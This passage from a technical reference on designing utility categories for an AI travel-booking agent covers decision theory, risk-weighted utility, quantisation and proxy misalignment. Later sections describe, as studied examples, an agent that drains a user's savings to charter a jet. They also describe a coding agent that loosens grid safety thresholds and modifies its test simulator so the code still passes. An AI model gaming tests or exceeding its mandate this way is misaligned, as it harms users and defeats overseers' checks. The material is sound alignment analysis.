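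In the *Jeffrey–Bolker framework*, probabilities and utilities both attach to propositions, so "late" can have a utility of its own. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, these propositions can include facts about the world and statements such as "I will book the coach". The framework does not require complete states, because every proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end.

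The utility of a broad proposition still has to fit the utilities of its parts. If $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true,

$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}.$$

For example, if 30% of trips have a short delay worth 0.725 and 10% have a long delay worth 0.575, "late" is worth 0.6875. If long delays become more common relative to short ones, the value of "late" falls, even though the traveller's tastes have not changed.

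In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski defends this approach by arguing against *reductive utility*, the view that a utility function must assign values to complete descriptions of the universe in the terms of our best physics. People care about things like human welfare, and it would be strange if their preferences needed a new foundation whenever physicists revised their theories.

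Demski also objects that reductive utility requires a utility function that a program can compute. Someone might assign utility 1 to every history in which a certain button eventually gets pressed and 0 to all others. No finite observation can establish that the utility is 0, because the button might still be pressed later. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent needs only consistent estimates of how good various events are.

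One reviewer agrees that tying utility to physics is a mistake but sees no need to abandon utility functions. These functions could apply to large-scale descriptions, such as which people exist and how they fare, while the agent learns physics as a detailed account of how those large-scale things behave. The reviewer adds that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not specify what language its propositions are in or how observations should change the propositions' utilities.

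The reviewer also gives a case in which estimates of events are no easier to compute. Someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button if the program ever halts. A computer can simulate this process step by step, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. Demski responds to criticism of such preferences by saying that he does not want to rule out preferences people may actually have, and that an agent could aim to limit its losses where no best policy exists.

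Another objection is that people do not deliberate the way the framework describes. Commenters' introspective reports conflict, so they do not settle whether this is true. One commenter describes considering how likely various consequences are, then how good they would be, and then combining the two. Another reports no such separation between beliefs and values when choosing how to spend an evening.

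There is also a technical problem, discussed by Joyce, that preferences in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework usually do not determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose two alternatives each have a 50% chance and are worth 1 and −1. Bolker's equations show that the same preferences fit probabilities of 60% and 40% with values of 1 and −1.5. Joyce's solution is to place separate requirements on beliefs. The booking agent already estimates its probabilities from travel data, so it does not have to infer them from the user's preferences.

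The coarse-category method requires the utility of "late" to stay the same across plans. Both sides of the disagreement about complete states allow "late" to have a utility, but they also allow that utility to vary with the plan, so their disagreement matters less to a designer than it might seem.

### How a learning agent can change the average

Suppose the traveller's past late arrivals had an average true utility of 0.75, which corresponds to a typical delay of about 28 minutes. The designer gives "late" a coarse utility of 0.75. The agent then discovers a cheap coach that always arrives exactly 120 minutes late, with a true utility of 0.50. The alternative is a flight with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of not arriving, which is worth $0.70 \times 0.975 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.6975$.

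The agent values the coach at 0.75 and books it, with a regret of 0.1975. Its probabilities for the categories are all correct, and 0.75 was the correct average for the traveller's past trips. The average became wrong only because the agent considered a plan that those trips did not include. Learning more about how often each option is late would not help, since the agent already knows that the coach is always late.

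Using the category's midpoint, 0.65, would have prevented this mistake, but it can cause the opposite one. If another coach were also certain to be late, but with the usual mixture of delays, it would be worth 0.75, and an agent using 0.65 would wrongly choose the flight. An average works better than a midpoint when future delays resemble past ones, but it can do much worse when they don't.

This problem can arise without an unusual coach. Suppose an agent's current plan arrives on time half the time, and otherwise arrives late with the usual average utility of 0.75. A tighter connection would raise the chance of arriving on time to 51%, but missing it would always mean a two-hour delay. Switching to it raises the plan's coarse value from 0.8625 to about 0.865, but lowers its true value to about 0.742. The agent gives up 0.12 in true utility for one more percentage point of punctuality, because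 it values every late arrival at 0.75, however long the delay. Searching through more plans gives the agent more chances to find trades like this, as later parts of this reference discuss under strong optimisation.

Averages can also mislead when all the plans are familiar. Suppose three quarters of past late arrivals were by air, with an average utility of 0.78, and the rest were by rail, with an average of 0.66. The overall average would be 0.75, so an agent using it would undervalue late flights by 0.03 and overvalue late trains by 0.09. Separate utilities for late flights and late trains would fix this but require one more number.

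A less demanding safeguard uses the agent's detailed predictions. The designer could record the distribution of delays used to calculate each average, and the agent could compare that distribution with the delays it predicts for a new plan. This comparison requires no further information about the user's utilities. If a coach would always arrive 120 minutes late and past delays were mostly around half an hour, the agent could ask for a new utility before booking.

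### Users who do not maximise expected utility

Even a stable distribution of outcomes within a category does not justify valuing the category by its average if the user cares about risk in a way that expected utility does not capture. Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* for people with such preferences, including those in the Allais paradox. Thoma and Weisberg explain and criticise the theory in *Risk writ large* (2017).

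To apply it, order the possible utilities from worst to best, $u_1, \dots, u_n$. Start with the worst, then add each improvement multiplied by a weight, which depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\bigl(P(\text{at least } u_i)\bigr)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's main example, a risk-averse person has $r(p) = p^2$, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's size.

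Return to the train with a 50% chance of arriving on time, whose late arrivals are equally likely to be worth 0.50 or 0.80. It has a 75% chance of a result worth at least 0.80 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.975. Its risk-weighted value is

$$0.50 + 0.75^2 \times 0.30 + 0.50^2 \times 0.175 = 0.7125.$$

If we value "late" first, it is worth $0.50 + 0.50^2 \times 0.30 = 0.575$ on its own. With that value for the whole category, the train is worth $0.575 + 0.50^2 \times 0.40 = 0.675$. The grouped calculation gives a lower answer because it applies the risk weighting within "late" and then again to the whole trip.

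This can change the user's choice. A flight with an 84% chance of arriving on time and a 16% chance of not arriving has a risk-weighted value of about 0.703. The user prefers the train, valued at 0.7125, but an agent that values "late" at 0.575 would book the flight.

Valuing "late" at 0.625 would fix this comparison by giving the train its correct value. But a trip certain to be late would still be worth 0.575, even with the same mixture of delays, so no single number for "late" works for both trips.

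Narrow categories still work for this user if the agent also uses the risk-weighted formula. Raising every utility by $e$ raises the risk-weighted value by exactly $e$, and improving some outcomes never lowers it. So if every coarse utility is within $e$ of the true one, each plan's risk-weighted value is off by at most $e$, and the earlier regret bound of $2e$ still applies.

Buchak accepts that grouping outcomes changes the answers, and restricts her theory to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on anything still unknown. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines the theory's explanation of the Allais paradox. Their version of the paradox has a top prize of $5 million instead of $2.5 million. If the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the risk-weighted values are 1 for the certain million and 0.9901 for the gamble, which matches the usual preference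 for the certain million.

But a person's life remains uncertain after they receive $1 million. To represent this, Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The guaranteed million is now worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the preference reverses. Changing the power $x$ in $r(p) = p^x$ does not recover the full Allais pattern at this level of uncertainty. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows it for $x$ between 2.05 and almost 2.9, but the person would have to be almost completely certain that no later misfortune could cancel the benefit of the million.

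A defender of Buchak could reply that $1 million also protects people against misfortune, so it should reduce the uncertainty. Thoma and Weisberg tried standard deviations of 0.4 with no prize, 0.2 with $1 million and 0.1 with $5 million. The gamble still had a slightly higher value, 0.945 to 0.944. Some other combinations produced the Allais pattern, but only with high risk aversion and very small uncertainty after a win. Thoma and Weisberg acknowledge that other risk functions or more realistic models of life's uncertainty might do better.

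Another reply is that people can decide for themselves how much detail matters, so they may treat $1 million as a final outcome. The booking agent could then treat "late" as a final outcome too. Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory's advice would then depend on how someone happened to describe the choice. A traveller who ignored the length of a delay when booking one trip might care about it when booking the next.

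They suggest that a person who needs a simplified description would do better to use ordinary expected utility. Buchak herself notes that, under some plausible assumptions, the two theories lead to nearly the same choices once all of life's uncertainty is included. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer at every level of detail, so it could serve as a shortcut for both. The shortcut can fail when the trip's own risks are all that matter. In the example above, the flight has a higher expected utility than the train, 0.827 to 0.8125, but the risk-averse traveller prefers the train.

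## Choosing the outcome categories

Narrow categories limit regret, and so do categories whose average utility stays the same across plans. The designer still has to choose the boundaries between categories, and one workable procedure for this has five steps.

1. List what the user cares about.
2. Cut wherever the true utility jumps.
3. Estimate the true utility of the best and worst reachable state in each category.
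4. Split the category that contributes most to the possible error.
5. Stop when the remaining error is smaller than the differences that decide choices.

### From a list of concerns to a set of categories

The designer first lists what the user wants, because this determines which outcomes are better for that user. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of a summer holiday, for which someone might want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs down. The designer then needs a variable to measure each item. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) recommends variables that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Delay", for example, is ambiguous until the designer decides whether a trip ends when the plane lands, when its doors open or when the traveller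 reaches the city.

Utility often jumps at events, such as a missed connection or a meeting that starts without the traveller, so the booking agent's first cut is at ten minutes. Moving it to 20 minutes would reduce the largest range, that of "late", only from 0.30 to 0.27, but would increase the range of "on time" from 0.05 to about 0.23. Most trips arrive on time, so the error in a typical comparison would grow.

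Looking for the best and worst state in a category can also reveal concerns missing from the list. If the worst way to be 90 minutes late is to arrive after the last bus, the designer has found another jump in utility and should split the category there.

The designer can choose which category to split with the ranking test from earlier, in which each category contributes its half-range times the two plans' combined probability of landing in it. For the flight and the train, "on time" contributes 0.030, "late" 0.1125 and "not arrived" 0.0025, so "late" is the one to split. "Not arrived" has twice the range of "on time" but contributes a twelfth as much, because the user nearly always arrives with either booking.

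Splitting "late" at 65 minutes halves its contribution and lowers the total from 0.145 to about 0.089. That is still too large to certify the flight, which led by 0.035. If the lead stayed the same, certifying the flight would take ten categories: two for arriving on time, seven for arriving late and one for not arriving.

The designer may reasonably stop sooner. If the train were better, booking the flight would lose at most the possible error minus the lead, which is 0.11 with three categories and about 0.054 with four. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) make the same point about preferences in general, that complete information takes a lot of effort to obtain and is mostly unnecessary for good decisions.

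Programs can also split outcomes into categories. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) represents a reward function as a tree of yes-or-no tests. The tests sort every combination of situation and action into one of the tree's leaves, and each leaf has a single value. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) grows such trees by repeatedly adding the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences. This rule replaced one that was faster to compute but only loosely related to those preferences, and the change consistently improved both the learned rewards and the agent's flying. Growth stops when no single split reduces the number of wrong predictions, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

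This stopping rule has a weakness that also affects designers who work by hand. Suppose a traveller values taking exactly one of two day trips at 1, and taking neither or both at 0.2. Sorting states by whether the traveller takes the first trip leaves a utility range of 0.8 in each group, and so does sorting by the second trip. Only sorting by both trips together narrows the range, so someone who tests one distinction at a time could give up too early.

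### Where to cut when utility has no jumps

The traveller's utility falls smoothly between 10 and 120 minutes, and no event marks a natural boundary between categories. Engineers face a similar problem, called *quantisation*, when they turn a continuous signal into a limited set of values. In *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, Lloyd (1982) studies a system that measures a voltage and transmits only which of several ranges it falls in. The receiver then substitutes one fixed voltage for each range. The ranges correspond to outcome categories and the fixed voltages to coarse utilities.

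Lloyd looks for the ranges and values that minimise the average squared error, and finds two conditions that the best scheme must satisfy:

- Each fixed value is the average of the signal values in its range.
- Each boundary lies halfway between the two neighbouring fixed values.

Max rediscovered these results in 1960, as Gray and Neuhoff recount in *Quantization* (1998), and engineers now call them the Lloyd–Max conditions. Lloyd's method for satisfying both conditions starts with arbitrary boundaries, calculates the average within each category, and moves each boundary halfway between the averages on either side. It then repeats these two steps, neither of which increases the error.

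Suppose short delays are more common than long ones, so that the probability density of a late arrival's true utility rises linearly from zero at 0.50 to its peak at 0.80. With an initial cut at 65 minutes, the average utilities are 0.733 for the shorter delays and 0.600 for the longer ones. Their midpoint is 0.667, which corresponds to a delay of 59 minutes, so the cut moves there. The next round moves it to 56 minutes, and it eventually settles at 52, with coarse utilities of 0.747 for the shorter delays and 0.624 for the longer ones.

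Lloyd warns that a scheme can satisfy both conditions without being the best. Gray and Neuhoff describe a later result that rules this out when the logarithm of the density is concave, meaning that it never curves upward, as is the case in this example.

Lloyd's tables also show how quickly extra categories reduce error. For a bell-curve signal with a variance of 1, the average squared error is 0.363 with two values, 0.118 with four, 0.035 with eight and 0.0095 with sixteen, so each doubling divides it by between three and four. With many values, every range in the best scheme contributes roughly equally to the total error, a result that Gray and Neuhoff trace to Panter and Dite in 1951. Repeatedly splitting the largest contributor, as in step 4, moves a set of categories towards the same balance.

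Lloyd's criterion is the average error, but the regret bound depends on the largest error. With the cut at 52 minutes, a two-hour delay has a coarse utility of 0.624 and a true utility of 0.50, so the regret bound is about 0.25. Two equal bands with midpoint values give a bound of 0.15. The choice of categories can also change which trips the agent books, and so which delays occur, whereas the choice of code does not change a telephone signal. Lloyd finds that equal ranges with midpoint values are optimal when every signal value is equally likely. They also minimise the largest error, so they are the safer choice for a designer who does not know which delays the agent's plans will produce.

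### What happens at a cut

Suppose the designer splits "late" at 65 minutes, with a coarse utility of 0.725 for shorter delays and 0.575 for longer ones. Arriving 64 minutes late instead of 66 is worth about 0.005 to the traveller, but it raises the score by 0.15. The agent overvalues those two minutes by a factor of more than 27.

The agent will accept too much risk for a small improvement that crosses a category boundary. If one plan is certain to arrive 66 minutes late and another has a 78% chance of arriving 64 minutes late and a 22% chance of never arriving, their coarse values are 0.575 and 0.5765. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, accepting a 22% risk of never arriving to save two minutes. The true values are about 0.65 for the first plan and 0.52 for the second, so the regret is roughly 0.13. This is within the bound of 0.15, but the agent would have chosen correctly with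 a single "late" category.

Category boundaries placed at real jumps in utility can also distort choices. The traveller's utility falls by 0.15 when the delay passes ten minutes, but the coarse utility falls by 0.25, from 0.975 to 0.725. The extra 0.10 is half the range of utilities within "on time" plus half the range within the category of shorter delays.

A US government programme applies a cut of this kind to airlines, ranking them by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe explain in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (2015) that this gives airlines a reason to concentrate on flights close to the threshold, and find that airlines differ in how they respond. According to an American Economic Association summary of the research, Continental's delays bunched at the threshold only after it introduced a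 staff punctuality bonus in 1995. The ranking alone was apparently not enough, so a cut matters most when someone both gains from crossing it and can control which side they land on.

In practice, control over the exact delay is limited. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, a set of slides on the same programme, notes that airlines cannot predict which flights will land 13, 15 or 17 minutes late, so they have to intervene while a flight is under way. This uncertainty also protects the traveller. Suppose the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 40-minute window. Shifting the centre of the window from 66 minutes to 64 moves only 5% of the probability across the cut and changes the score by 0.0075. The true change is still about 0.005, so the agent now overvalues the two minutes only slightly.

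More bands make each step smaller. With seven equal bands between 10 and 120 minutes, crossing a cut changes the score by about 0.043. Straight lines between breakpoints, like those in the recommender system IncVNM, would remove the steps. In this example, a line from 0.80 to 0.50 needs two numbers, the same as two bands, and matches the traveller's utility exactly. But lines only work for variables with a numerical scale, and many outcomes, such as losing a suitcase, have none.

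### How many categories are needed

So far the traveller has cared only about delay. Now suppose that delay, fare and comfort can each change the true utility by up to one third. The designer wants every category to have a range of at most 0.1, so that regret is also at most 0.1.

Sorting states by utility itself would take ten categories (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), however many attributes there were. But the designer would first need to know the utility of every state, which is what the method is supposed to avoid. Abel and colleagues faced a similar circularity when they merged situations by their action values, since they first had to solve each problem exactly.

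Sorting by observable attributes avoids the circularity but takes far more categories. The ranges from the three attributes add up within a cell, so each attribute can contribute only one thirtieth. This requires ten intervals per attribute, or a grid of $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ cells.

If utility is a sum of one term per attribute, the designer can instead specify ten values for each attribute and let the agent add them up. Thirty values then give the same accuracy as 1,000 cells. This works because most of the cells are redundant. With equal steps in each attribute, the 1,000 cells have only 28 different coarse utilities.

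| Attributes | Bands of utility | Cells in a grid | Values if utility is a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 60 |

The table assumes that the attributes matter equally and together span the whole scale from 0 to 1. Real problems can be easier, because a tree of cuts divides only the parts of the grid where utility varies. For example, if a trip that never arrives is nearly worthless whatever its fare and comfort, one category can replace 100 or more cells. Combining several users' categories can make the problem harder.

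### Additive and generalised additive utility

A utility function that is a sum of one term per attribute is called *additive*:

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

An agent with an additive utility function only needs to know how likely each delay, each fare and each level of comfort is, not how likely each combination of them is, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

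This simplification is valid only if the user does not care how the attributes combine. The user must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each individual attribute the same probabilities. The textbook section *Factored Utility* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a travel example that fails this condition. A plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day are *complements*, since either is worth much less without the other. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of both bookings or neither, and a second offers an even chance of only the plane or only the hotel. Each booking has a 50% probability in both gambles, so every additive function scores them equally, but most travellers would prefer the first.

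Attributes can also be *substitutes*, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. For someone who would enjoy only one outing a day, two outings on the same day are substitutes. According to the textbook, the same outings may become complements if they are near each other and far from the hotel, because a second outing could make the long journey worthwhile. The designer therefore has to consider the user and the trip before assuming that the attributes' values can be added.

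*Generalised additive* utility keeps the sum but allows a term to cover several attributes, and allows terms to share attributes. Suppose breakfast matters only to someone with a hotel room. Utility could then be one term for the plane and hotel together, plus another for the hotel and breakfast:

$$u(\text{plane}, \text{hotel}, \text{breakfast}) = u_1(\text{plane}, \text{hotel}) + u_2(\text{hotel}, \text{breakfast}).$$

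Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) give the condition for this in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*. The condition, which goes back to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, is that the user must be indifferent between gambles that have the same joint probabilities for each group of attributes that appears together in a term. Here, the user's preferences between gambles must depend only on the joint probabilities of plane and hotel, and of hotel and breakfast.

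If the condition holds, the designer can work out the utility of a full combination from simpler ones. With "no plane" and "no breakfast" as defaults, the utility of a plane, hotel and breakfast together is the utility of a plane and hotel without breakfast, plus that of a hotel and breakfast without a plane, minus that of a hotel alone. The hotel's utility is subtracted because the first two numbers both include it. If the three numbers are 0.90, 0.15 and 0.05, the full combination is worth 1.00. Their errors can add up, so if each is off by up to 0.02, the total can be off by up to 0.06.

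The individual terms are hard to interpret because the designer could add any function of the hotel attribute to $u_1$ and subtract it from $u_2$ without changing the total. In Braziunas and Boutilier's example, the same utility function can be written so that the first term gives two options values of 10 and 5, or so that it gives them 5 and 10. The designer therefore cannot fill in each term separately by asking which options look better within it, and has to fix defaults first.

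For three attributes with ten levels each, an additive function needs 30 values, two overlapping terms need two tables of 100 entries each, and a full grid needs 1,000 entries. The saving over a full grid grows with the number of attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier test their approach on a problem with 26 variables, where a full table would have over 67 million entries even if every variable had only two values.

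### Recognising a category in the agent's model

The designer's categories also have to match something in the agent's model of the world. In chess, the designer can guarantee this by writing the rules and the winning positions into the program. An agent that learns its model has to find the match itself, using the designer's description of each category.

*Model-based Utility Functions* shows how a designer's description could be matched to part of an agent's learned model. Its example is a small simulated world with three yes-or-no variables, two of which the agent observes. The agent gets a utility of 1 when its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. The two observed variables go through a repeating sequence of seven steps. They have only four joint values, so the agent needs a third variable to explain the sequence. Once the agent has learned a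 model with a third variable, the designer's description can be matched to that variable.

The description would be ambiguous if the model had more than one unobserved variable. "Arrival time" would be ambiguous too if the agent's model had separate variables for touchdown and for the doors opening. A description can also come to match a different variable as the agent revises its model. It might first match the scheduled arrival time and later the actual one, which would change the agent's choices even though the designer had not changed any utilities.

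If utility is attached to a hidden variable in the model rather than to what the agent observes, the simulated agent has no reason to overwrite its own observations, although it can. Doing so would make it worse at predicting the hidden variable. A booking agent that scored trips by the status on an airline's website would instead benefit if the website always showed "on time", even when flights were late. The result covers only a very simple world, in which the agent's actions cannot affect the hidden variable.

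Even with the right variable, the agent will sometimes assign a state to the wrong category. Let $C$ be the actual category, $L$ the category that the agent's classifier reports, and $c_C$ and $c_L$ their coarse utilities. Let $\mu$ be the highest probability of a wrong report under any available policy. A correct report does not affect the score, and a wrong one changes it by at most $R$, the highest coarse utility minus the lowest. So for every policy $\pi$,

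$$\left|E[c_L \mid \pi] - E[c_C \mid \pi]\right| \le P(L \ne C \mid \pi)\, R \le \mu R.$$

As in the original regret bound, the error counts twice:

$$\text{regret} \le 2e + 2\delta R + 2\mu R + \eta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the agent's predictions of the classifier's output. With $R = 0.925$, a classifier that is wrong up to 3% of the time raises the booking agent's bound from 0.30 to about 0.36, assuming accurate predictions and a perfect search.

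The actual effect depends on which categories the classifier confuses. Reporting a trip that never arrived as "on time" changes its score by the full 0.925. If "late" is split at 65 minutes, reporting a 66-minute delay as one of the shorter delays changes the score by 0.15. But the score is about equally far from the true utility either way, because that utility, about 0.647, is nearly halfway between the two coarse utilities. Small measurement errors near a cut are therefore mostly harmless where utility is smooth, but matter more where it jumps.

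A low error rate on past trips does not guarantee a low $\mu$. Suppose 3% of past trips were by a coach that always arrives two hours late, but its operator reports every arrival as on time. A classifier that relies on these reports classifies 97% of trips correctly but misclassifies every coach trip. The agent values the coach at 0.975 and books it over a flight with a 95% chance of arriving on time and a 5% chance of arriving late. The traveller loses more than 0.4, because the coach is worth only 0.50. To catch this, the designer has to check the classifier's accuracy separately for each kind of plan the agent can choose.

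## What happens when the categories leave something out

Suppose the traveller also cares about their savings, but the designer set the coarse utilities by looking at ordinary trips on scheduled services. Every on-time arrival on those trips was worth between 0.95 and 1.00. The agent then gains access to the traveller's bank account and learns how to charter aircraft. Arriving on time with the savings gone is worth only 0.20 to the traveller, but the agent still scores it at 0.975.

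The regret bound depends on the largest error in any reachable state. Once the agent can charter a plane, that error rises from 0.15 to 0.775 and the bound from 0.30 to 1.55. Utilities range from 0 to 1, so the new bound guarantees nothing. If the designer moved "on time" to its new midpoint of 0.60, the agent would prefer to be late, which is set at 0.65. The designer has to split the category instead, and to split it they must first notice that savings matter.

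Checking the utilities against past trips would not reveal the problem. The regret bound holds only if the error is small for every policy the agent could choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error that is small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation finds.

More capable agents find more of these policies. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans gets the traveller there on time by sacrificing something the designer forgot. An agent that considers ten plans at random has a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. If these plans also score highest, the second agent will nearly always choose one. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

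Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. A designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but could not list every such trick in advance.

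### Goods that the proxy does not name

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when a designer names only some of the things a user values. A state has $L$ attributes, and the user always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the agent a proxy utility function that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that proxy utility.

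Their example is a website that recommends content, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with little of either.

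| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the agent helps, because revenue and engagement are scarce and increasing them reduces diversity and well-being only a little. After the halfway point, each gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to get it, but the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

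Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase a named one. This alone need not be a disaster, since the user in the table ends up only 1.86 below the starting point.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for much larger losses. It requires that, for any utility level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$. Then for every $u$, however low, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the user with no more than $u$ if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

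Diminishing returns normally satisfy the compactness condition. The condition fails if, for example, utility is $x + y$ and the constraint is $x + y \le 10$. The agent can then keep lowering $y$ and raising $x$ by the same amount forever without making the user worse off.

### What a top category changes

These theorems assume that the proxy increases with every improvement in a named attribute. They do not apply directly to a coarse utility function, which is flat within each category. Suppose the website's designer counts any result with revenue and engagement of at least 5 as satisfactory. An agent certain of a satisfactory result then gains no utility by raising revenue or engagement further.

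It also incurs no penalty for waste. Revenue and engagement of 5 with diversity and well-being of 0 would be just as satisfactory, though the true utility would be only 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such waste in part of their analysis by assuming an *efficient* agent, which takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs to improve the named ones. Starting from the first row of the table, an efficient agent with the "satisfactory" category would stop at a true utility between 18 and 20, which is higher than at either the start or the end of the original process.

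However, agents are rarely certain of reaching the top category, so a booking agent can always look for a plan that makes an on-time arrival slightly more likely.

| Plan | On time | Not arrived | Coarse value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled flight | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Chartered jet, using all the savings | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.974 | 0.200 |

The agent charters the jet, with a regret of about 0.77. The top category limits the possible gain over the scheduled flight to 0.00925, but it doesn't limit how much the agent will sacrifice for that gain, because the savings don't affect the score.

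The same thing can happen to the website if revenue and engagement fluctuate, because each extra bit of attention to them then makes a satisfactory result slightly more likely. Expected coarse utility therefore rises smoothly with both, and by the same argument as before, maximizing it pushes the omitted attributes to their floors.

### How fragile is value?

AI safety researchers often discuss these failures by asking whether human value is *fragile*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with using the word this way in 2009. The claim is that if someone slightly changes an accurate description of human values and optimises the world for the result, that world will have little value by the original standard.

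They test a version of this claim in a world with finitely many states. Researchers can ensure that an agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction $\beta$ of states, but the errors in those states can be any size. A value function is *catastrophic* if every sufficiently powerful agent that optimises it brings about the worst state. If people do not consider any state perfect, a value function that misvalues only one state can be catastrophic and still meet this limit.

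In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 matches people's values for 75% of the settings but will still cause a crash.

The result is less bleak if people consider many states perfect. In a world of 1,000 states, of which 300 are perfect, a catastrophic function has to misvalue all the perfect states and the worst one, which is at least 301 states. If it valued even one perfect state correctly, that state would tie with the worst, and some optimisers would choose the perfect state.

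Coarse categories create ties of this kind. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe starts with a probability for each state, multiplies it by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for the state and $k$ is its optimising power, and rescales the results to sum to 1. As $k$ grows, all the probability moves into the top category, but the states within it keep their original proportions. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary on-time trips were ruinous, 1 in 1,000 would still be ruinous under extreme optimisation. This protection disappears when the agent chooses among uncertain plans, because the chartered jet no longer ties with the scheduled flight.

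There are good reasons to doubt that small errors are usually fatal. The theorem shows that a catastrophic function can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Familiar illustrations tend to leave out a whole value, such as consciousness or the avoidance of boredom, whereas a description learned from many examples might be only slightly wrong about everything. Cross and colleagues report a related criticism by Neth, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes, when a designer could use a simpler function that depends on all of them. They reply with conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute.

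The disagreement depends partly on the size of the errors in states the agent can reach. The regret bound requires errors to be small everywhere, but the railway agent has one enormous error. The disagreement also depends on whether people can correct mistakes faster than the agent gains influence. A somewhat wrong utility function is much more dangerous if an agent takes control suddenly and keeps the same goals forever.

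### How much the designer has to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the user's values an agent would need to avoid a catastrophe. They define catastrophe using two points of comparison. One is the *contemporary value*, $V_0$, which is the best expected result from a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or what the user wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless.

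The *primordial value*, $\overline V$, is the best expected result of choosing a goal in the same ignorance and then optimising it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so $\overline V$ can be far below $V_0$. A result is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ chosen between $\overline V$ and $V_0$. An agent can therefore cause a catastrophe in this sense by doing much worse than an incompetent agent would.

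One of their theorems covers outcome categories. If an agent that knows its environment avoids catastrophe, its proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - q}\right]$$

bits of information about the true utilities. Here $q$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. To find $p$, take the highest probability with which the agent could bring about a given category, average it over the environments the agent might face, and use the figure for the most attainable category.

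If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. Dividing by $p$ can make the total much larger. The agent may be unable to bring about a given safe category, so the designer has to identify roughly $1/p$ of them before one is likely to be attainable. If $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Half a megabyte is not much, so the claim that safety requires a prohibitive amount of data depends on much larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome, including all future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. The designer might then need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes.

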